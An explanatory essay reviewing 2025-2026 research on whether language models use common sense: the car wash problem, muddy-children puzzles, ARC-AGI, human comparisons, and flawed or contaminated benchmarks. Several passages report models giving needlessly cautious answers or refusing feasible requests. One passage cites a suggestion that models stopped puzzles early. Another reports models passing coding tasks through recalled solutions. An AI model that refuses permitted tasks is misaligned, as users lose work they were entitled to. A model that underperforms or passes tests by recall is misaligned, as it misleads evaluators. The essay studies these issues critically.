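Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. The last column supports this for GPT-5.4 and several others, but four of the ten models were right at least 96 percent of the time on that type of scenario. The remaining errors of these four were mostly excess caution, which S counts as heavily as a missed constraint. In practice a missed constraint can be much worse, because someone who walks to the car wash does not get a clean car, while someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the gift card.

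### How one model went from 0 to 100 percent

A model's answer to the car wash question can also depend heavily on the accompanying instructions. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash 100 metres away, using six prompts 20 times each. The four steps in the table are an interview technique in which the speaker describes the situation, task, action and result.

| Added to the question | Answers that recommended driving |
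|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| An expert role | 0 of 20 |
| The role and facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 6 of 20 |
| The role and the four steps | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the four steps and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The four steps contain no information about the car, yet they helped more than the facts did. Jo attributes this to the step that made the model state the task. With the role and the four steps, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Since a language model bases each new token on the text before it, a task description that mentions the car makes "drive" a more likely answer. The last two rows differ by one answer, which is too little to show that the further background helped.

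The same four steps were much less effective inside a long prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports tests from March 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the next version of the model. With the short prompt, the model was right in all 20 runs, and in all 100 runs of a further check. Jo then put the steps into a commercial interview-coaching program's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long. The model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

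The long prompt included an instruction to "lead with specifics", which Jo thinks made the model state a conclusion before reasoning. One response recommended walking, then worked through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be there. Answering before reasoning is a plausible cause of the error, but the experiment did not isolate it, because the long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and to follow rules about style, length and numbers.

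Jo's tests also had no version of the question in which walking was right, so a prompt that made the model favour driving in general would raise the score just as much as one that made it notice the constraint. The task descriptions suggest that the four steps helped the model notice the constraint, but a test that paired questions where driving is right with questions where walking is right would be better evidence.

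Li and colleagues ran such a test with four models and three general prompts, which asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved S, with DeepSeek R1 scoring 0.04 higher when asked to break the goal into parts.

A fourth prompt instructed the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place was missing. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy barely changed when the constraint held, but its score S fell from 0.84 to 0.53 because it gave the cautious answer far more often when there was no constraint. A tester who used only the original questions would have missed this drop.

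This is consistent with Jo's result, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from zero on one question, while most of the models in the paired test had little room to improve when the constraint held. But a prompt that helps one model answer the car wash question correctly may not help with another model or another errand.

Grading can also distort a paired test. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade responses and told it which constraint the scenario was about. When the constraint had been removed, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When it wasn't told the constraint, it graded all 480 sampled responses correctly.

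### Knowing the constraint and using it

A model that recommends walking may lack the fact that a car wash needs a car, or it may have that fact and fail to use it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the bare question wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself 95 percent of the time. That question almost states the answer, but the model still had to supply the fact that the car must be at the car wash.

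Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, worked with an earlier set of 100 scenarios. For each of two models, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values to tell whether the constraint was present or removed. On scenarios not used in training, the classifier was right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. The models' internal values therefore differed between the two versions, but this does not show that the models used the difference when answering.

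To test that, the team stated the constraint explicitly in a second prompt and copied some of the resulting internal values into the model while it processed the original question. In Qwen3-14B, this shifted the score towards the right answer by 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 600. The effect was much smaller when the constraint was absent. In GPT-OSS-20B, copying the values had almost no effect on the answer, even though the classifier could detect the constraint from them. These results come from copying values at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where the classifier was most accurate.

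SaliTrap, a benchmark from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026), tests for the same gap with impossible tasks. Its 1,145 requests invite a calculation but rest on a false assumption. In one, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect. In another, someone asks how many trips it takes to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. The requests contain six distracting numbers on average, and models did worse on those with more numbers.

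A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and declined the task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing on 54.8 percent of the requests, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5 percent. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30 percent. The team kept requests that strong models had failed, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They also understate how often the models noticed the problem. GLM-5.1 passed on 27 percent of the requests, but on another 44 percent it recognised the problem and did the calculation anyway. A user might find some of those responses acceptable, for example if the model warned that the supermarket would refuse the tokens and then worked out the price.

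Wu and colleagues retested the cases in which a model had recognised the problem but complied. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the underlying claim was realistic. The four models they tested gave a correct explanation 90 to 97 percent of the time. When the models were given the full request and a hint that it might be impossible, three of them recovered in at least about 90 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered in 60 percent.

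The team concludes that models have the relevant knowledge but that the framing of the task suppresses it. However, the team repeated only cases in which the models had already shown this knowledge. Repeating the cases in which a model never mentioned the problem could have shown whether the knowledge was missing.

The experiment also included no possible tasks, so a model that called every claim unrealistic would have scored perfectly. The same doubt applies to a prompt that told models to check first whether a task was feasible. The prompt raised GLM-5.1's pass rate from 26 to 57 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13 to 43 percent, but nobody measured how often it made them refuse a sensible request. The results from CORE-100 suggest this is worth measuring.

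### Newer models and a famous question

Newer models have little trouble with the original wording. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all recommended driving and explained that the car had to be there. Each gave only one answer, so the test does not show how reliable they are. Claude Fable 5 also called the question "a classic trick question", which suggests it recognised this question or its type.

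Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, told IBM that the example no longer works because it has been on Reddit and "It's been learned." A model that has learned the example may answer it correctly and still fail on similar errands. In July 2026, five months after the original post, Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models chose driving only 46 percent of the time. No published results appear to cover how the models released in autumn 2026 do on the original question or on pairs like those in CORE-100.

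## Pattern matching and common sense

Critics often explain errors like the car wash answer by saying that language models match patterns and lack common sense. Nobody can test that claim without defining the terms, and researchers' definitions lead to different predictions about how a model will handle a new input.

### Three definitions and their predictions

In *Machines like Us* (2022), Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque define common sense as the ready use of ordinary knowledge for practical ends. By this definition, someone who walks to a car wash to get their car cleaned, despite knowing that the car has to be there, is failing to use common sense. A system with common sense may be bad at algebra, but it should handle an unfamiliar everyday situation if it has the relevant facts, and its answer should change when one of those facts changes.

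François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in learning new skills. By this definition, a high score on a task alone is little evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain almost any skill with enough training examples. Intelligence depends on how much practice a system needed, given what it already knew. An intelligent system may start badly at an unfamiliar game but should improve after a few attempts.

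*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) proposes a scale between memorising and reasoning instead of a choice between them. In what it calls *pattern-based reasoning*, a model recognises a problem as a variant of a familiar template and applies the template's solution. Memorisation is the extreme case, in which the model has met the same problem before. At the other end, the model works out the answer from the facts of the particular case. The table gives the expected result for a model that relied entirely on one method.

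| Method | Same problem again | Same structure, new story | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Template matching | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Inference from the facts | Right | Right | Right |

Template matching in this sense can be powerful. A pupil who has learned the quadratic formula can solve any number of equations that nobody has written down before. A test that changes only names and numbers therefore cannot distinguish template matching from inference.

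### Puzzles about what others know

Gabay and colleagues based their test on a classic puzzle about muddy children. Ten children can each see everyone's forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then asks in repeated rounds whether each child knows if their own is muddy. Suppose you are one of the children and see exactly one muddy forehead. If that child knows the answer in the first round, she must see only clean foreheads, so yours is clean. If she doesn't know, she must see a muddy forehead, and it can only be yours.

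A short formula solves every puzzle of this type. If k children are muddy and the father has announced that at least q are, the muddy children know their own state in round k − q + 1 and the clean ones know a round later. A model that has learned this formula can solve these puzzles without reasoning about what each child knows.

The team used three well-known stories with this structure and wrote four new ones, including one about gymnasts who each receive a list of everyone else's results. They then let each of the ten characters see only a random selection of the others. The formula no longer works in this version, so a solver has to list the possible situations and cross out those that conflict with the answers so far. The team made 1,400 puzzles in all. They always asked about the first round in which the model's character could work out its own state, so the right answer was "yes" or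 "no", never "I don't know".

The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a model's "yes" or "no" is right with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

| Model | Known story, usual structure | New story, usual structure | Known story, new structure | New story, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
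| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing a puzzle's story but keeping its structure made almost no difference to scores, which rules out simple recall of the famous puzzles. Changing the structure lowered every model's score sharply. GPT-5 did better when the story changed too, perhaps because the famous stories suggested the usual solution. GPT-5 nano's score of 0.08 is far below chance, so it probably answered "I don't know" most of the time rather than applying the wrong formula.

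Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar structures and have limited ability to reason about knowledge. They acknowledge that the new structure is also harder. The same elimination procedure solves both kinds of puzzle, but only the usual structure has a shortcut. In the harder puzzles, the announcement was that at least eight of the ten characters had the property. That leaves 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 possible situations, which a computer can check instantly but a person would struggle to keep track of. The team did not test people, so the drop in score may be due as much to difficulty as to unfamiliarity.

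The required format may also have affected the scores. The prompt told models to write the answer before the explanation, so a model that does not reason before replying had to answer at once. The four models in the table reason first. The team left out five others that scored close to chance even on the ordinary version of the muddy children puzzle, including Claude Opus 4.6 with 46 percent.

### ARC-AGI, a test of learning something new

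Chollet designed a test, ARC-AGI-1, to fit his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2 contains harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions or a stated goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win.

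Reasoning models have largely solved the grid puzzles. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $2.33 per puzzle and 72 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.74 per puzzle, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The foundation also holds a yearly competition in which programs must run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was 24 percent, at $0.20 per puzzle. A year later the best entry scored 91 percent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

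Scores on the games rose even faster. R&D World reported an early ranking in which Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.5 percent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results for later models come from Faisal and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The other set-up also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

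| Model | Standard set-up | Hidden reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The score accounts for how many moves a player needs, because Chollet's definition concerns efficiency. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 52 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

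People were still much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at a game at about $12.78 each. Neither comparison counts what each player had learned before the test, although Chollet's definition depends on it. A model may need few moves because it trained on many similar games, and outsiders cannot check how many GPT-6 Astra trained on.

GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It recorded the objects, their positions and the rules it had worked out in a compact notation of its own, then used this record to plan several moves ahead. Marcus (2026) had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* he called this vindication. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is.

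The competition entries also show how much of a score can come from engineering around a model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used an openly available model to score 87 percent on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-2 and 76 percent on the one for ARC-AGI-3. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, so the system learned about each game without changing the model's weights. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design choices, so part of the skill came from the person who built the system.

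ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games also avoid everyday knowledge so that people from any background can play. A model could therefore solve every game and still recommend walking to the car wash, even though answering that question correctly takes no new skill. Chollet's definition and Brachman and Levesque's describe different abilities, and a system can have only one of them.

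### People make many of the same mistakes

Those who say a model only matches patterns usually assume that people do something better. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this assumption by giving 433 short everyday scenarios to 46 language models, and some of them to each of 142 people. Each scenario had a blank and two possible answers. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader chooses whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move either of them.

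People chose the right option 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did better when the object to the north was a distant city than when it was a painting or a box. They also tended to expect an effect where there was none. They were right 92 percent of the time when an action changed the state of an object and 79 percent when it left the object as it was. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose results were most like theirs, averaged 61 percent and did worse on the same kinds of scenario. Its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's across the 22 combinations of category and question format.

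Carelessness does not explain the human errors well. People in a second group often repeated a mistake when asked the same question again, and some wrote justifications for it.

Some of the errors may instead reflect a sensible reading of an odd question. When coffee stood on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 percent of people said the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced by stew, fewer than 1 percent did. Readers who are told about a stew and a stove in consecutive sentences will naturally assume that Ali means to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan mark answers based on that assumption wrong because the stew is on the table. The result shows that changing the coffee to stew strongly influenced people's answers, but it is weaker evidence that they reasoned badly.

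### Which parts of a model produce the likeness

Similar mistakes can have different causes, so Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models. They studied *attention heads*, components that pass information from one part of a text to another (the paper often calls them neurons). For each scenario, they wrote edits that change the right answer, such as "north" to "south", and edits that don't, such as "painting" to "mountain". They ran the model on the original text but replaced one head's output with the output it had produced for an edited text. They classed the head as sensitive to abstract structure if the edits that change the right answer had more influence on the model's answer, and as sensitive to content if the other edits did.

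When they next switched off even a few content-sensitive heads, Gemma's answers became much less like people's. Switching off abstract heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The combined results for 15 models were similar. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people probably rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning too. They think this suits everyday life, where the details of a situation usually matter.

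Part of this result follows from the design. In an additional set of scenarios, the versions differed only in irrelevant content, so only parts of the model that respond to content could account for differences between them. The inference from models to people is also indirect, because researchers switched off parts of the models, but not parts of people's brains. The paper does not deny that both people and models can represent abstract structure. Its participants could presumably see, on reflection, that turning around does not move a painting.

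The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90 and 87 percent right, and they resembled people less because they avoided many human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect the workings of these models, but they suspect that better training led them to form abstractions suited to the task, rather than more abstract representations in general. Their results still undermine the common argument that a system cannot reason if irrelevant wording affects its answers, since the same argument would show that people cannot reason. People also did worse than language models on riddles that really had a trick.

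### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, the knowledge or ability a system has, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. Almost any adult can explain what makes a number even. Yet Studdiford and Lupyan cite a study by Lupyan in which people often took 798 for odd, and many who got it right still said it was "less even" than 400. Nobody concludes from these mistakes that the participants don't know the rule.

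Chaz Firestone, a psychologist, applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). A machine may fail where people succeed because it lacks an ability or because the test makes that ability hard to show. Firestone argued that researchers should put people and machines under constraints as similar as possible before drawing conclusions about what either can do.

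OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game from the benchmark in which no leading model on the official ranking had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the low score reflected both the model and a set-up that discarded its reasoning after each move.

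The distinction is useful only if anyone who claims hidden competence names the conditions that would reveal it. Otherwise, they could explain away any failure. OpenAI named two settings, and the score rose when it changed them. The car wash question offers similar evidence, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually corrected itself after one follow-up question from Jo. By Brachman and Levesque's definition, however, the model still showed a lack of common sense, because it needed a reminder to use what it knew.

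### Can behaviour show that an ability is present?

Good performance can mislead too. People readily see a mind behind fluent text, as users of the simple chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, describes several critics' responses to this tendency. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot connect words to the things they stand for, however well it writes. Marcus likewise argued that a program that had learned to tunnel through the brick wall in the video game Breakout had no concept of a wall, because small changes to the game defeated programs of this kind.

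Rushing extracts from such arguments the general rule that behaviour is evidence of a mental ability only if there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability, such as a design feature that the ability requires. Rushing argues that this rule has an absurd consequence when it is stated in terms of probabilities.

The rule cannot take its simplest form, in which failures count against an ability but successes never count for it. The probability of an ability before a test is the average of its probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is, so if a failure lowers it, a pass must raise it.

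The full rule is subtler, because it lets a pass count once the tester knows that the feature is present. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that. Without the feature, the system cannot have the ability. With it, the chance of the ability is 60 percent before the test and 90 percent after a pass. The overall chance before the test is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. According to the rule, a pass must not change this figure while the tester remains unsure about the feature, so

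0.9 × P(feature | pass) = 0.3,

and P(feature | pass) is one third. Passing the test has lowered the chance that the system has the feature from 50 to 33 percent, and failing it would raise that chance. But the feature was supposed to help produce the behaviour.

Rushing concludes that testers should drop the rule and revise their theories of how a system works based on what it does. Even then, a pass is evidence of an ability only to the extent that a system with the ability would pass more often than one without it. Shortcuts can make the two almost equally likely to pass, which is a weakness of Levesque's crocodile question.

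### Famous proofs and missed constraints

By the end of 2026, language models had solved math problems that had been open for decades. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, but scored only 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. He reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction. Recall cannot explain such a result. Template matching could explain it only if "template" included general techniques that a model combines in new ways, and mathematicians use those too.

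Yet models of the same year missed simple practical constraints. GPT-5.4, for instance, was right in fewer than half of the car wash scenarios in CORE-100. Most of the proofs came from newer models than the documented errors did, so the contrast partly reflects a difference between generations. But newer models also struggle with less clearly defined work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The models tended to rely on first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. These tasks require professional judgement as well as common sense, so the failures are somewhat different.

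A mathematical conjecture states all its conditions, and a proof can use anything that follows from them. The car wash question leaves out the fact its answer depends on, so the model has to pick out that fact from thousands of true ones about cars, walking and washing. Long, difficult deductions give a model little practice at picking out the relevant fact.

A proof checker also lets a model succeed when most of its attempts fail. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of working, 5,000 independent attempts will produce at least one correct proof more than 99 percent of the time, and the checker can discard the failures. Someone who asks about an errand usually gets a single reply that nobody has checked. A famous proof is therefore the best of a model's attempts, whereas an accuracy figure for everyday questions describes a typical attempt.

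Checking answers also matters in training, because reinforcement learning depends on scoring them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Marcus likewise expected GPT-6 Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

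### A gap in training or a gap in understanding

Some of these differences suggest that the gap comes from what training covers. Developers can generate endless mathematics problems and check the answers automatically, but they have few ways to score advice about errands. Writers also rarely state that a car has to be at the car wash, because every reader knows it. On this view, models should improve wherever developers find suitable practice and can score it reliably, and varied practice should also help with situations outside the training set. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to nearly 100 percent within six months, which shows how quickly a weakness of this generation of models could disappear. The rise does not show whether practice on similar games, better memory or a more general ability was responsible.

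Others see a gap in understanding. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report that researchers trace many basic errors to next-word training, which favours completing familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning. Some also blame the lack of a body and goals, since a language model learns mostly from text rather than by acting in the world and seeing what happens, as a child does. The survey describes several weaknesses in terms from psychology, including poor *inhibitory control*, the ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation calls for another. That description fits the car wash error. If this view is right, training a model on errands will fix its errors on errands, but the same weakness will appear in some other everyday situation.

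The evidence does not clearly favour either side. When a model corrects an error after one question, missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the error, which counts against the strongest claims that text cannot teach such facts. But a model that has a fact and doesn't use it lacks part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding. The two views also overlap, since sufficiently varied training could produce understanding, as it did in the small networks that learned a general rule only after practising many combinations.

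The two explanations make different predictions about transfer. To test them, researchers could train a model on errands in which an object has to be at the destination, then test it on unrelated constraints, such as a shop's closing time or a tool that cannot do the job. The test would need minimal pairs to rule out the possibility that the model had only become more cautious. If accuracy rose only on the errands, the training would have supplied another template. If it also rose on the unrelated constraints, that would suggest the model had learned to check in general what a plan requires before recommending it.

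## Why a single pass or failure can mislead

A transfer experiment of this kind would show little if the supposedly unrelated constraints were already in the training data, or if people disagreed about the answers. The same problems affect any probe. A failure counts against a model only if the question is sound, and a pass may rest on bad reasoning, as it did for Perplexity's Sonar. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, so an odd error does not by itself show a lack of general intelligence.

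### Inputs that were not new

Most developers don't publish their training data, so testers usually have to guess whether a question is unfamiliar to a model, and they can guess wrong. For example, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, did unusually well on sketches, paintings and clip art. Researchers had long used such pictures as OOD tests for models trained on photographs, but they weren't unfamiliar to CLIP, which had learned from hundreds of millions of web images.

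Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, examined 200 million of these images and found that at least 16 million were drawings, paintings or similar pictures. When they trained CLIP only on photographs, it did significantly worse on such pictures. Earlier researchers had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6 percent of the images they kept were such pictures, so CLIP had still trained on the kind of picture it was tested on.

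For text, testers often count how many times something appears in public sources, as Sharma and Chopra did with GitHub projects. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index that counts any exact string in 46 terabytes of text, usually within seconds. A high count is good evidence that a phrase is familiar to models trained on the web. A count of zero is much weaker evidence that it is unfamiliar, because the index misses paraphrases and any private data a developer may have used.

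Other methods look for traces of the training data in the model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) estimates from a model's internal values how often a term occurred in training, but warns against strong conclusions without further information. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but can identify only documents the model has memorised.

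The surest remedy is to control the training data, as Zhao and colleagues did with their letter puzzles. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch on simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. The stories contain almost no typing errors, so a misspelt word is new to the model.

Testers can also invent inputs that the web is unlikely to contain. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced six new ways of distorting pictures for this purpose. The distortions were hard for many models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers, so an unfamiliar input does not guarantee failure.

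### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the impossible puzzles

A model can also fail because a question is too long, too hard or impossible. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase in steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. N disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

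On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they could have written more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three people, at most five pairs can cross, but the tests included puzzles with six or more pairs. The marking program counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure.

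Lawsen also objected that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not for 13 (81,910). When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well in a small number of trials. But most of the models in the original test failed before nine disks, well within the limit. Lawsen suggested that they had chosen to stop early.

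In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended their main conclusion by showing where the errors occurred. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. River Crossing failures mostly began at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

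Another possible cause is that small errors accumulate. If each token is right with probability p, all T tokens are right with probability p^T, which is only 37 percent for p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, it did slightly worse. This suggests that random sampling was not the cause, but even without it a model can make a small mistake somewhere in hundreds of steps.

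In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-person boat, yet struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

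The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the original. These models could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi but made mistakes when they carried out the moves themselves, and giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues argue that a test of reasoning should not allow tools, though a program would be enough for someone who only needs the solution. They also suggest that River Crossing was harder than expected for its length because larger examples are rare on the web, which would make familiarity part of the explanation. A tester can avoid the worst of these problems by running a solver on every puzzle first and asking for the answer in more than one form.

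### Answer keys that reject right answers

Mistakes in marking are common even in widely used tests. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real software problems and checks the results automatically. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one task, a model could pass only by creating a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description.

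OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the test's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some automatic checks were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

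*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised questions from 15 benchmarks to remove wrong answers and ambiguities. Leading models still failed some elementary word problems. Those failures are stronger evidence of model error than the original scores, because a faulty answer key is less likely to explain them.

### Published questions and later passes

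Once a question is public, a model may pass because its training data contained the answer. Researchers can check for this by writing similar new questions and comparing the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with a new set called GSM1k. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, from 43.7 percent on the old problems to 35.7 percent on the new ones. As with GSM-Symbolic, scores may drop partly because the new questions are harder, so a drop is more suspicious when it is much larger than other models' drops.

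Xu and colleagues used their index to search public text for test questions. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80 percent of its 50-character passages appeared in a collection. The table gives the share of contaminated questions in two older collections and in two snapshots of the web from early 2025.

| Test | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM (to 2022) | January 2025 snapshot | Next snapshot |
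|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The values for AIME 2024 had to be zero because nobody had written the problems yet. The differences between the last two columns show how much the result depends on the snapshot. In DCLM, 83 percent of the contaminated questions appeared with the right answer in the same format as the test.

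OpenAI found more direct evidence of recall when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a detail that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the software's later release notes. Passing a broken task can therefore be a sign of contamination. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions.

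Searching a model's training data for the exact text of a test problem misses versions of that problem that are worded differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's public training data for such versions. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of a set of problems from the programming site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the versions they found.

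The team also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the half with no reworded versions in training. It did not rise on a related test, but that comparison is weak because the model was close to guessing there. When reworded versions made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, roughly their natural rate, accuracy on the half without them still rose by 10 to 11 points.

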